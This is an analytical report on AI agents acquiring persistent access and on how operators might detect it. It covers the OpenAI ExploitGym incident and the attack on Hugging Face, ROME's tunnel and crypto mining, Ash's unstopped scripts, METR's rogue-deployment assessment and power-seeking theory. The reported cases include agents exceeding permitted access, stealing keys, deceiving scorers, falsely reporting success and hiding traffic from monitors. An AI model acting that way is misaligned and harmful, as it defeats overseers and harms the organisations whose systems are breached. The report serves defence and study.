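The second request was for Ash to write the time of its last check into its heartbeat checklist and watch for the file going out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, then announced "Setup Complete!" and moved on. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the problems, including that the scripts would be hard to stop later. It left both running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

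In the third attempt, Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

In the fourth case, the user told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation had lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 text tokens by the time Shapira and colleagues described it. The agents designed a coordination protocol and created a skill for using it. Flux also created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely, and ending the conversation would not by itself delete that job.

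The nine-day conversation would have cost only $1.20 at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, even if all 60,000 text tokens were output. The true figure may be higher, because Shapira and colleagues do not specify whether their count includes earlier messages that the agents reread before replying. Ye and Tan describe a loop that lasted about as long but led to a $47,000 bill, so a job's duration is a poor guide to its cost. A spending cap low enough to end that loop could easily have let this conversation continue.

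Ash's scripts used even fewer resources and gave hardly any control, because they only updated and watched one file. But they ran on the owner's server at the request of someone with no authority over it, and the same steps would have started a script that did more. Shapira and colleagues do not report when the scripts ended or who stopped them.

These jobs seem to have been left behind by accident. The second and fourth requests asked for ongoing activity but gave no end point. The first gave one, and Ash respected it. Each request was tried only once, which is too few to establish that the end point made the difference. Repeating the requests with and without an end point would be an easy test.

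Shapira and colleagues argue instead that the agents lack a self-model, which would let them recognise when a task exceeds their competence, and that they create permanent processes without being aware of it. Ash's answer about the ten files complicates this explanation, because Ash described the danger correctly when asked but didn't stop the two scripts it had already started. Asking an agent at the end of each task what is still running might therefore catch some leftover processes, but the answer would need checking, since agents in the study often reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise.

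Some requests had lasting effects without leaving a process running. One researcher asked two agents to remember their conversations with her, and each agent started a file that grew with every exchange. She also sent about ten emails with large attachments, and the email server then stopped working. The agents had not told their owner about the growing use of storage, which a cap on text tokens does not cover.

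In another case, someone other than the owner gained lasting influence over an agent through an outside document that the agent had recorded in its memory. The agent shared the document with a second agent without being asked. A list of running processes and scheduled tasks would not include the memory files or the document.

The researchers were looking for failures and state that they did not try to estimate how often failures occur. Their cases show that an ordinary request can leave a permanent process behind, but not how many such processes an average owner should expect.

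### Unrequested persistence in a worm study and in training

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports two runs in which an agent set up persistence that nobody had requested, and the researchers removed it. The agent's goal was to keep a replica running, which favoured this step, so these runs are weak evidence that agents would do the same on tasks that don't reward persistence.

The training of ROME, an agent model developed at Alibaba, is a more surprising case because its tasks did not call for lasting access. *Let It Flow* (2025), the model's technical report, says the team learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems from the training servers, as well as traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several runs, and the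 training records showed that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

According to the report, the agent opened and used a tunnel to a machine outside Alibaba's cloud, a connection that could let someone outside reach a machine inside. It also diverted some of the graphics processors (GPUs) provided for training to mine cryptocurrency. No task prompt had asked for either action, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

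*Let It Flow* calls these events side effects of reinforcement learning, which is possible, but it describes no experiment that would establish this. It does not quote the logs, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent wrote the mining commands itself or ran someone else's code that contained them. It also does not identify who controlled the machine at the other end of the tunnel. The report leaves unclear how long the access lasted. The traffic coincided with particular episodes, so the tunnel may have closed when its episode ended, in which case the agent's unrequested access did not outlast the episode. In response, the team generated examples of safe behaviour for later training, but the report gives no time for anyone closing the tunnel.

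A meter would register the mining far more than the tunnel. Mining needs a lot of computation and takes GPU time away from training, which raised operating costs, according to the report. An open tunnel needs almost no computation and little data, and it uses no text tokens while idle. But the tunnel could give an outsider far more control than the mining, because the outsider could use it to send commands to a machine that the firewall was meant to protect.

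Even the mining might not show up on a meter that only totals GPU hours. The GPUs were already set aside for training, so the total would be the same whether they were training a model or mining. A meter would have to separate the hours by process. According to the report, the first signal came from security monitoring, not from the training curves. The report mentions no cost alert for either event.

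### A $5 cap that starts again every hour

Spending by a persistent job can also escape a cap that counts it correctly, if the cap resets between runs. Suppose an operator caps each session of an agent at $5, and the agent has left behind a job that wakes a model once an hour. Each time, the model reads 25,000 text tokens and writes 5,000, which costs $0.20 at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. If every run counts as a new session, each one uses 4% of the cap. The job never breaches the cap, but over 30 days it spends

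24 × 30 × $0.20 = $144.

This arrangement is realistic. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* lets users run a job in the agent's main session or in an isolated one. An isolated session costs less because the model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation, so operators have a financial reason to choose it. That choice would also reset any per-session cap.

The table shows how the hourly job would fare under different limits.

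| Limit | When it would stop the job |
|---|---|
| $5 per session, with a new session for each run | Never |
| $5 per session, with every run in the same session | After 25 runs, just over a day |
| $50 in total | After 250 runs, on the eleventh day |
| $150 per month | Never in a 30-day month, because the job spends $144 |
| No cap, but an expiry after seven days | After 168 runs and $33.60 |

A monthly cap also resets, only later. The job costs $148.80 in a 31-day month, so under the $150 cap it could run for a year and spend $1,752 if nothing else used the allowance. A cumulative cap of $50 never resets, so it would stop the spending, but it would not delete the job. The scheduler could keep trying to start it every hour, and the job would resume as soon as someone raised the cap. The seven-day expiry deletes the job, however much it has spent.

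None of the spending limits would catch a job that makes no model calls, or one that runs on someone else's machine and uses someone else's account, because the agent's operator isn't charged for it. The machine's owner might be charged. Heroku, which hosts applications, bills customers for a scheduling process for as long as it runs, even while it is only waiting. An owner who rents a separate machine for such a process would see it on the bill. But if an agent adds the job to a server that was already running, the owner's bill may not change.

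## What the cases cost and how much control they gave

The table below compares the main cases. None of the organisations involved has published what it cost an agent to gain access, so most entries under metered cost are "unknown". Action counts exist for two cases. Anthropic numbered the actions in the run in which an agent opened a PyPI account, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a forensic analysis in which Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

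| Case | Route | Metered cost | Control gained | How long it lasted | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Access token found in a file | Unknown | Power to delete production storage | Unknown | Unknown |
| University of Cincinnati | Wider permissions | Unknown | 107 skills and a program for the whole machine | 18 hours for the program, until the third day for the skills | An oversight agent, then a fuller review |
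| OpenAI's package server, 26 June | New accounts | Unknown | Administrator rights | About nine days | OpenAI's staff |
| The same server, 13 July | Stolen signing key | Unknown | Power to forge administrator access tokens | At least six days | OpenAI's staff |
| The same server and a cluster, 19 July | Signing key left by earlier agents | Unknown | Administrator rights over both | About a day | OpenAI's staff |
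| Hugging Face | Leaked access tokens | About 17,600 actions, price unknown | Commands on 41 production machines | About three days | Hugging Face, with Modal's help |
| AISI's test | New GitHub accounts | Unknown | Identities that could publish code | Up to three days before the runs ended, then until the clean-up | AISI and GitHub |
| Anthropic's test | New PyPI account | 1,881 actions in the whole run, price unknown | Right to publish packages | About an hour for the package, unknown for the account | PyPI removed the package |
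| Ash's scripts | Persistent jobs | Unknown | Updating and watching one file | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flux's scheduled job | Persistent job | About 60,000 text tokens for the related conversation | Checking for another agent's messages | Unknown | Unknown |
| ROME | Tunnel to an outside machine | Unknown | A possible way into a training server | Unknown | Unknown |

### What the cases have in common

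In the cases with detailed records, creating an account, copying a key or starting a script took few actions. The work beforehand varied much more. At PocketOS the agent found a file, while Mythos 5 searched at length for an email address and a phone number. A budget can cut a long search short, but it has almost no effect on an agent that comes across a working credential.

The access usually went well beyond what the task needed. OpenAI gives an extreme example from training, in which an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time. The site's interface had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself root access, which carries full administrative rights, and changed the time. It received a positive reward. Ash's two scripts are an exception, since they controlled a single file.

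For seven of the eleven cases, the table lists someone who removed at least part of the access or cut the agents off from it. It lists no case that ended because a budget ran out. This is partly because the table includes only access that somebody noticed. The durations also cover only that access, and unnoticed access probably lasts longer.

### Where the cases differ

The agents with the widest control were all taking cybersecurity tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had asked them to break into something and ran them without the usual classifiers, so these cases are a poor guide to how often an agent doing office work will create an administrator account. The agents at PocketOS and in Cincinnati were doing ordinary work, and the limits on them were mostly written instructions. Ash and Flux fall in between, because their tools and accounts were real but researchers were trying to make them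 fail. ROME was still in training.

The harm an incident caused also did not match the lasting control it gave an agent. PocketOS's customers lost a day of business, but the agent kept no control afterward. The signing key let its holder act as any user of OpenAI's package server for at least six days, yet OpenAI reports no effect on its customers. A company that ranks incidents by damage would put the PocketOS deletion far above the theft of the signing key, even though an agent could still have done more the next morning with the key.

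### Does a key matter while no agent is running?

A key does nothing until someone uses it, and an agent can use it only while running, which costs money. On this view, an operator can ignore leftover keys as long as it controls what it spends on running agents, because a key is harmless if there is no money to run an agent that could use it.

The objection depends on what else can use the key. At time t, let m(t) be the number of running processes that can use it and that the operator meters, and let u(t) be the number that can use it but run outside the operator's meters. Both counts include ordinary programs as well as agents. The key is idle when

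m(t) + u(t) = 0.

A budget can bring m(t) down to zero. The objection holds if m(t) then stays at zero and u(t) was zero all along.

The events of 12 July give it some support. When many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once, activity fell sharply, although their credentials kept working for more than a day afterwards. But Wijk and colleagues also attribute the fall to the attack having produced nothing useful for fooling the scorer, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Although m(t) fell, it did not reach zero, and the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code the next day.

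A week later, m(t) rose again at OpenAI when agents with their own budgets used the signing key that earlier runs had left behind. An operator that keeps running agents can't assume that a key will stay unused once the run that obtained it has ended.

In other cases u(t) was above zero. The script that agents placed on Hugging Face's machines used computing time that Hugging Face paid for. The attack's main base was the sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal. Fortune (2026) reports that the customer's code had an unsecured public endpoint. According to OpenAI, agents used this sandbox to query other companies' services with exposed credentials and to share data with other runs. Any charge for the extra computing would have gone to the customer, who had no part in the evaluation and no reason to budget for it.

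Agents on the message board also set up automatic triggers on their own tasks. Submitting an answer set off the agent's trigger, which sent information about the scorer to the board after the agent had stopped running. These triggers probably ran on OpenAI's machines, but a budget measured in text tokens would still not have counted them.

Running out of budget can lead an agent to use someone else's resources. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from a careers charity that covers AI risk, describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to consult an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account it had been given. The account had no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer checked only its output, searched online for a free model and used that instead. The limit on the account worked as intended, but it did not stop the agent from continuing at another provider's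 expense.

So the objection is right that access needs something to run it, and wrong to assume that the operator's meter sees everything that runs.

### Which budgets still bind

A hypothetical search shows which kinds of cap still have some effect. Suppose that finding a flaw and extracting a key takes $2,000 of model use, that agents can continue from each other's notes, and that using the key afterwards costs $5 per run.

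With a cap of $100 per run, no single agent can finish the search, but twenty agents working in succession can. Each later run then uses the key for $5, or 5% of its cap. If all the agents together have $1,000 a month, the search takes two months, because the notes remain when the budget resets. If they have $1,000 in total, the search stops halfway. The total limit has to apply from the beginning, because once the key exists, $1,000 would pay for 200 runs that use it.

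The cap that works in this example applies to the running total for the whole group of agents. It also has to cover the computing they use, because none of these caps would count work done in a sandbox that a stranger rented.

It is hard to decide which agents belong to the group. The agents that stole OpenAI's signing key and those that reused it were in different evaluations, so a separate cap on each evaluation would not have covered them together. In AISI's test, an agent running on OpenAI's model took over a GitHub account opened by one running on Anthropic's. Neither company's billing would show both agents, but AISI had started all the runs and could have put them under one limit. The operator is therefore better placed to set the cap than the model's provider.

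A shared cap can disrupt ordinary work, since one agent stuck in a loop can use up everyone else's allowance. Operators may have to set the cap high enough that it stops only large or prolonged efforts. It would still help against a search like the one at OpenAI, which was large and prolonged.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

The hardest case for any budget would be a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside AI companies could have started one between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored agents.

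METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The opportunity came largely from inherited permissions. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent working for an employee usually has that person's tools and permissions, including permission to start jobs on the company's cloud machines. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model would. He found that the system that monitored agents could miss some of these jobs, which would have given an agent enough unmonitored computing to run about one copy of a frontier model.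 Anthropic was fixing such gaps as they were discovered.

The company would still pay for the job even if nobody monitored it, and 80,000 Hours lists billing records among the evidence that could expose a rogue deployment. But a company that runs many copies of a model could easily overlook the charge for one more. The agent would have needed no new credential, because the employee's rights already covered the job.

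Agents were weak at the steps that had to follow. To last for weeks, they would have to keep their credentials working, start backup copies and leave consistent records, all without one serious mistake. Rein put together 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that a misaligned model taking rogue actions would be caught within days, or weeks at most. METR found similar weaknesses in open-ended work generally. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs.

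Only Anthropic was tested from the inside in this way, so METR has less evidence about opportunity at the other three companies. The companies could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of their information, and could redact what they had shared. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

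METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 44 incidents used in the assessment of motive. In each, an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from participating companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. That number reflects how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models compare with others. A grader running on Claude Opus 4.7 scored the severity of the incidents, seven of which involved that same model.

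In 25 of the 44 incidents, agents both exceeded their task and deceived someone about it. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The attack on Hugging Face went beyond these incidents. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although all the instances they noticed were small, obvious tests.

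The July events otherwise fit METR's assessment fairly well. They were not a rogue deployment as METR defines it, because OpenAI had started every run, even though it did not know what the agents were doing together. The agents regained administrator rights about a week after OpenAI's first clean-up, so their access survived an ordinary response, but not the much larger effort that began on 19 July. METR had predicted in its report that more robust deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026, with whichever companies are willing to take part.

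### Why agents take more access than they need

One explanation for why agents acquire control is that it is useful for almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to acquire it whatever their purpose. A competing explanation is that training has rewarded agents for getting a good score by any available means, which on an impossible task include using other people's credentials. If the second explanation is right, better tasks and better grading should remove much of the problem.

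The first idea is instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted this. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that certain intermediate aims, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, would serve a wide range of final goals. A credential that will still work next month is a good example of such a resource.

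Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A toy version gives the idea. An agent must choose between two doors, with one possible outcome behind the first and three behind the second. Its goal ranks the four outcomes, and every ranking is equally likely. The outcome it likes best is behind the second door with probability 3/4. With n outcomes behind the second door, the probability is

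n / (n + 1).

The second door is more likely to lead to whatever the agent wants, so the agent can prefer it without valuing open doors for their own sake. The theorem extends this to sequences of decisions in environments with certain symmetries. For most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep more outcomes within reach. It therefore tends to avoid shutdown, because a system that has been shut down can reach very few outcomes. "Most" here means most of the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to different states.

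Critics have questioned how far the theorem applies to real systems. It describes optimal policies, and a trained model may be far from optimal for any simple reward. Developers also don't choose rewards at random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents whose desires are chosen at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concluded that such results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The bias he found would matter less for an agent whose score is settled when its run ends, since it gains nothing from options that open up afterwards.

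OpenAI favours the second explanation, reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one of its training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent gained access to the original, copied it, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such cheating rose over the training runs behind the July incident. It describes the incident as an outlier that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. A company has reasons to prefer an explanation that makes its accident exceptional, but evidence from other developers' models also points to difficulty as a cause. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR made it hard enough.

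The targets of the agents' deception are better evidence. OpenAI found little sign that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts were always trying to fool the automated scorer. An agent that wanted to keep its access long term would have had more reason to worry about people, because people revoke credentials.

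One of the board's main coordinators also seems to have treated access as a way to get a score. It hoped Hugging Face's machines might help run the ExploitGym targets, and sent other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

Some evidence fits these explanations less well. AISI saw agents break out of bounds even when they had instructions for solving the task as intended, and ROME's mining did not help with its tasks. Neither explanation fits the agents that ended their own runs to help others, since an agent pursuing its own score would not give it up and one protecting itself would not volunteer to stop. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, which may explain this behavior.

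The two explanations can also combine. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argued that training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action and need not create a desire for reward. A model repeatedly rewarded for gaining root access might then develop a habit of gaining it, even on tasks where it doesn't help. This habit would look much like a general drive for control, although a faulty grader would have caused it. Before the July incident, METR wrote that it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

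The table lists some observations that would help to separate the explanations.

| Situation | Expected from reward hacking | Expected from a general tendency to gain control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can solve the task as intended | Little extra access | Extra access anyway | Mixed: 93% of tasks discussed on OpenAI's board were ones no model had solved, but some of AISI's agents had a working route |
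| The access stops helping with the task | The agent abandons it | The agent keeps or protects it | One coordinator seemed to lose interest |
| The agent can choose how long a credential lasts | No preference for a life beyond the run | A preference for the longest life | Unknown: OpenAI does not say who chose one year |
| The agent has already secured full marks | It stops acquiring access | It continues | No clean case, because the agents at OpenAI wrongly doubted that their flags would count |

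Another entry in OpenAI's timeline may bear on the second row. Pods and storage volumes that agents had created on OpenAI's cluster disappeared at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before staff began to stop the evaluation. The timeline does not record who deleted them. If the agents did, they gave up some access without being told to, perhaps to tidy up or to hide what they had done.

Experiments would be more informative than reading more transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Investigators could then give the same model solvable and impossible versions of a task and compare how much access it takes. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. If a model trained without the episodes that rewarded unauthorised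 access did not seek it, reward hacking would be the better explanation. If the model still sought it, the tendency would have to come from something else, such as the remaining training or the general usefulness of control.

Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the model and blocked its own researchers from using it.

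## What monitoring would catch

Gaining access usually leaves a record, even when it uses too little of a budget to be noticed there. A service keeps an entry for each key it issues, and a server lists each user it adds. Monitoring turns these entries into alarms. This works only if the operator can read the record and somebody acts on the alarm. OpenAI failed at both in the summer of 2026, and its technical report gives enough dates to distinguish the two failures.

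### The record each route leaves

The table sets out an alarm for each of the four routes to lasting access.

| Route | Event that leaves a record | Who holds the record | Rule for an alarm | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | A service issues a key or access token | The issuing service | An agent obtains a credential that will outlast its run or that carries administrator rights | Copied, leaked and forged credentials |
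| Account | A server or website adds a user | Its owner | A program creates an account that no person requested | Accounts on public websites |
| Persistent job | A scheduler registers a job, or a process starts | The machine's owner | A job or process remains after the run | Scripts on other people's machines, and new lines in a heartbeat checklist |
| Wider permission | Someone edits a role, policy or settings file | The service or machine concerned | A right appears without a matching approval | Rights that were too wide from the start, and root access gained through a flaw |

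The rule for credentials would have caught the one-year access tokens that OpenAI's package server issued on 9 July, but not the access token at PocketOS, which people had issued before the run began. When an agent copies an existing key, the issuer records nothing until someone uses the copy, and that use looks like the owner's. An alarm then has to rely on a change in behaviour, such as an unfamiliar network address or a sudden rise in requests. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine identities that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". Forged access tokens are easier to detect in principle, because a server that records every token it issues can raise an alarm when someone presents one that is not in the record.

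The two administrator accounts of 26 June fit the rule for accounts, because agents created them and no member of staff had asked for them. But both were local accounts on the package server, so an alarm attached only to a company's central user directory would miss them.

An operator can catch persistent jobs by listing the processes and scheduled tasks on its own machines when a run ends and raising an alarm for any that remain. This would have found the two scripts that Ash left running. A permission alarm can also cover refused requests, which often come before a successful one. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package server on 6 July, about 35 hours before the first success. An alarm on those attempts would have given more than a day's warning, although badly configured programs also produce refused requests all the time.

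The biggest gap is in monitoring other organisations' systems, and it affects every route. When an agent in AISI's test opened a GitHub account, GitHub had a record of the new user but no information about the run, while AISI had the transcript and a log of outgoing traffic. A traffic log usually shows only which site a machine contacted and how much data it sent, because encryption hides the rest. The transcript shows what the agent typed into the sign-up form, so it is the best record the operator has of an outside account.

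Transcripts help only if someone searches all of them promptly. Anthropic found its agents' intrusions months late, and its first search missed one. AISI's staff acted within days, but they had noticed unusual traffic, not the accounts.

### Comparing inventories before and after a run

An operator can also look for the access itself instead of trying to detect when the agent gained it. In an inventory comparison, the operator lists the credentials, accounts, scheduled jobs and permissions that exist before and after a run, and has someone explain every difference.

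1. Before the run, an administrator lists every credential, account, persistent job and permission on the systems that the agent can reach. Each entry includes its scope, its expiry date and the name of the person who answers for it.
2. When the run ends, the administrator stops the agent and makes the same list again from the systems' own records. The agent's own report is no substitute.
3. The administrator subtracts the first list from the second.
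4. For each entry that is left, the administrator looks for a named person who needs it and asks until when.
5. The administrator revokes whatever nobody claims and reverses any unclaimed change to a permission.
6. The administrator makes the list a third time, since a job or account that survived the clean-up may have replaced what the administrator removed.

The subtraction can be written in symbols. Treat each entry as a combination of an item, its scope and its expiry date. If L₀ is the set of entries before the run, L₁ the set afterwards and O the set of entries that a named person claims, the administrator revokes or reverses everything in

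(L₁ \ L₀) \ O,

where the backslash means "leaving out". A key whose scope has grown counts as a new entry, because the combination has changed, so the comparison also finds widened permissions.

Suppose, for example, that an agent repairs a software team's failing build overnight. The comparison might produce these differences.

| Entry after the run | Before the run | Who claims it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
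| Key for publishing builds, valid for 30 days | Absent | Release manager | Keep |
| Key for testing a connection, no expiry date | Absent | Nobody | Revoke |
| Account called "build-helper" | Absent | Nobody | Disable |
| Nightly build job | Absent | Release manager | Keep |
| Right to write to a second repository | Read only | Nobody | Return to read only |

If the nightly job runs under the "build-helper" account, disabling that account breaks a job someone wants. This will happen fairly often, because people who ask for a job rarely know which accounts it depends on, and it is a good reason to disable unclaimed accounts for a week or so before deleting them.

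A comparison on the night of 26 June would have shown OpenAI two new administrator accounts that nobody claimed. Some of its runs lasted for days, so a comparison at the end of each run would have come too late. Operators of runs that long also need to make the list every day. When many thousands of agents share one server, the comparison can't show which run created an entry unless every run has its own credential, but the administrator can still revoke the entry without knowing which run created it.

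Copying a key changes nothing on the list, so the comparison would have missed the theft of the package server's signing key on 13 July. It would also miss any problem that existed before the first list was made. noze's summary of Hugging Face's technical report describes a shared account that had administrator rights over several clusters because someone set it up incorrectly. Agents used those rights on 11 July, but the comparison would not have flagged the account because it would have been on both lists. To find it, the company would have had to ask who needed each entry on the first list as well as each new entry.

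The operator can't make either list for other organisations' systems. It can search the transcript for every site where the agent registered or submitted a key, then ask those sites to close the accounts and remove the keys. This depends on the sites' cooperation, as AISI's clean-up depended on GitHub's.

### What OpenAI's staff knew and when they acted

A company can miss an event, or notice it and let it continue. More sensors help only with the first problem. The second requires clear authority to stop a run and a low threshold for using it. OpenAI's record contains examples of both problems. The table includes Hugging Face's detection for comparison, and all times are in UTC.

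| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission | No action reported | Failure to act, on the published account |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym and the message board | Let the evaluation continue | Failure to act |
| 4–5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found an administrator account and plugins | Took the server offline and rebuilt it | Found the access about nine days late |
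| 8–13 July | OpenAI lists no alert | Nothing | Failure to see |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring had produced several signals | Locked the agents out on 13 July | Connected the signals late |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Failure to see |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reported unusual identity-related calls at OpenAI | Began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 | Five and a half hours passed |

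The sighting in May was perhaps the most valuable of these chances. The research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face began training on 11 June, and OpenAI writes that it trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI reviewed written reasoning and found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. If the company had closed both routes in May, the model might not have learned to look for them, though it could have learned something similar from other tasks.

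The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program contacts many machines to see which network services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. By then the first administrator account was at most 28 hours old, and OpenAI does not report that responders found it that day.

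The advice is partly understandable, because someone on call would expect a hacking test to produce suspicious traffic. But the responders had already found agents moving through a shared server, which the test did not call for. Stopping the run that day would have come before the first confirmed use of a plugin, on 29 June, but it would not have removed the administrator accounts, which existed independently of the run.

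When the server failed a week later, staff acted and found more. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time, or did not understand its significance. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen agents using it in May, but this information had not reached the people who decided whether evaluations could resume. Evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

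Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts more weight on inadequate monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Forlini's explanation fits 8–13 July, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days without setting off any alarm that OpenAI has reported. It fits May and June less well, because staff then had enough information to intervene.

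OpenAI also had a hint from outside the company. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. The two companies identified the attacker only on 20 July, by comparing their evidence. Hugging Face's evidence included the network name of OpenAI's package server.

Of OpenAI's three alerts, only the one on 19 July was about access itself. The port sweep was part of a search for access, and the alert on 5 July followed an overload. The 19 July alert concerned calls to the systems that manage identities and rights, which the rules for accounts and permissions would cover. It came two hours and 40 minutes before agents read 956 secrets, and nearly five hours before they created another administrator account. OpenAI writes that it connected the alert with ExploitGym "later" but gives no time, so it is unclear how much of the delay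 was spent working out what the alert meant and how much was spent deciding what to do.

All three alerts fell on a weekend. OpenAI does not report whether this slowed its response.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face first noticed the attack with a system that uses a language model to separate likely threats from routine noise in security data. The company flagged the intrusion after connecting several signals, because no single event was enough to reveal the agents.

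According to noze, several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together while it was spreading. Agents ran their first command on a production machine at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July and took their last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday, 46 hours later. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's own figure of "roughly two and a half days", which fits if the count starts when agents first obtained production credentials. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not always happen before. It has not published the time of the first signal, so it is unclear how much of the 46 hours passed before monitoring detected anything and how much passed afterward.

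Much of the difficulty came from the number of actions to review. Agents took about 7,700 of their 17,600 recorded actions on that Saturday alone. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. Failed attempts are useful evidence that something is wrong, but having so many makes it hard to tell what the intruder has achieved.

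An alarm for deleted data would not have gone off while the agents learned what they could delete. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents made a destructive request to a cloud service, they asked it only to simulate the result. The agents had also encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as a search after decoding, so an organisation that relied on the plain search would have left most of the stolen secrets usable.

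Elastic, a security software company, matches each stage of the intrusion with detection rules that its customers can switch on, and claims that its existing rules already cover such behaviour. That may well be true, but Hugging Face's monitoring also produced signals, and the delay came in working out that they were related.

Hugging Face needed records from outside its own systems to reconstruct the attack. According to the company's description, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked sandbox at Modal while stopping the intrusion, and matched them with the company's own logs. Without access to that sandbox, they would have had a much less complete list of what the agents had tried and taken.

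Hugging Face used language models for this work as well, and completed in hours what it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused many of the requests, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. An operator that relies on a language model for monitoring should therefore check beforehand that the model will not refuse to analyze real attack data.

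### Chain-of-thought monitoring and auto-review

OpenAI's main new safeguard is to monitor its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before and between its actions. Automated monitors check this text and the agent's actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents this way, but had paid less attention to research workloads such as the July evaluations. The monitoring now covers training and evaluation of its most capable models, and OpenAI aims to extend it to every workload in which a model can use tools.

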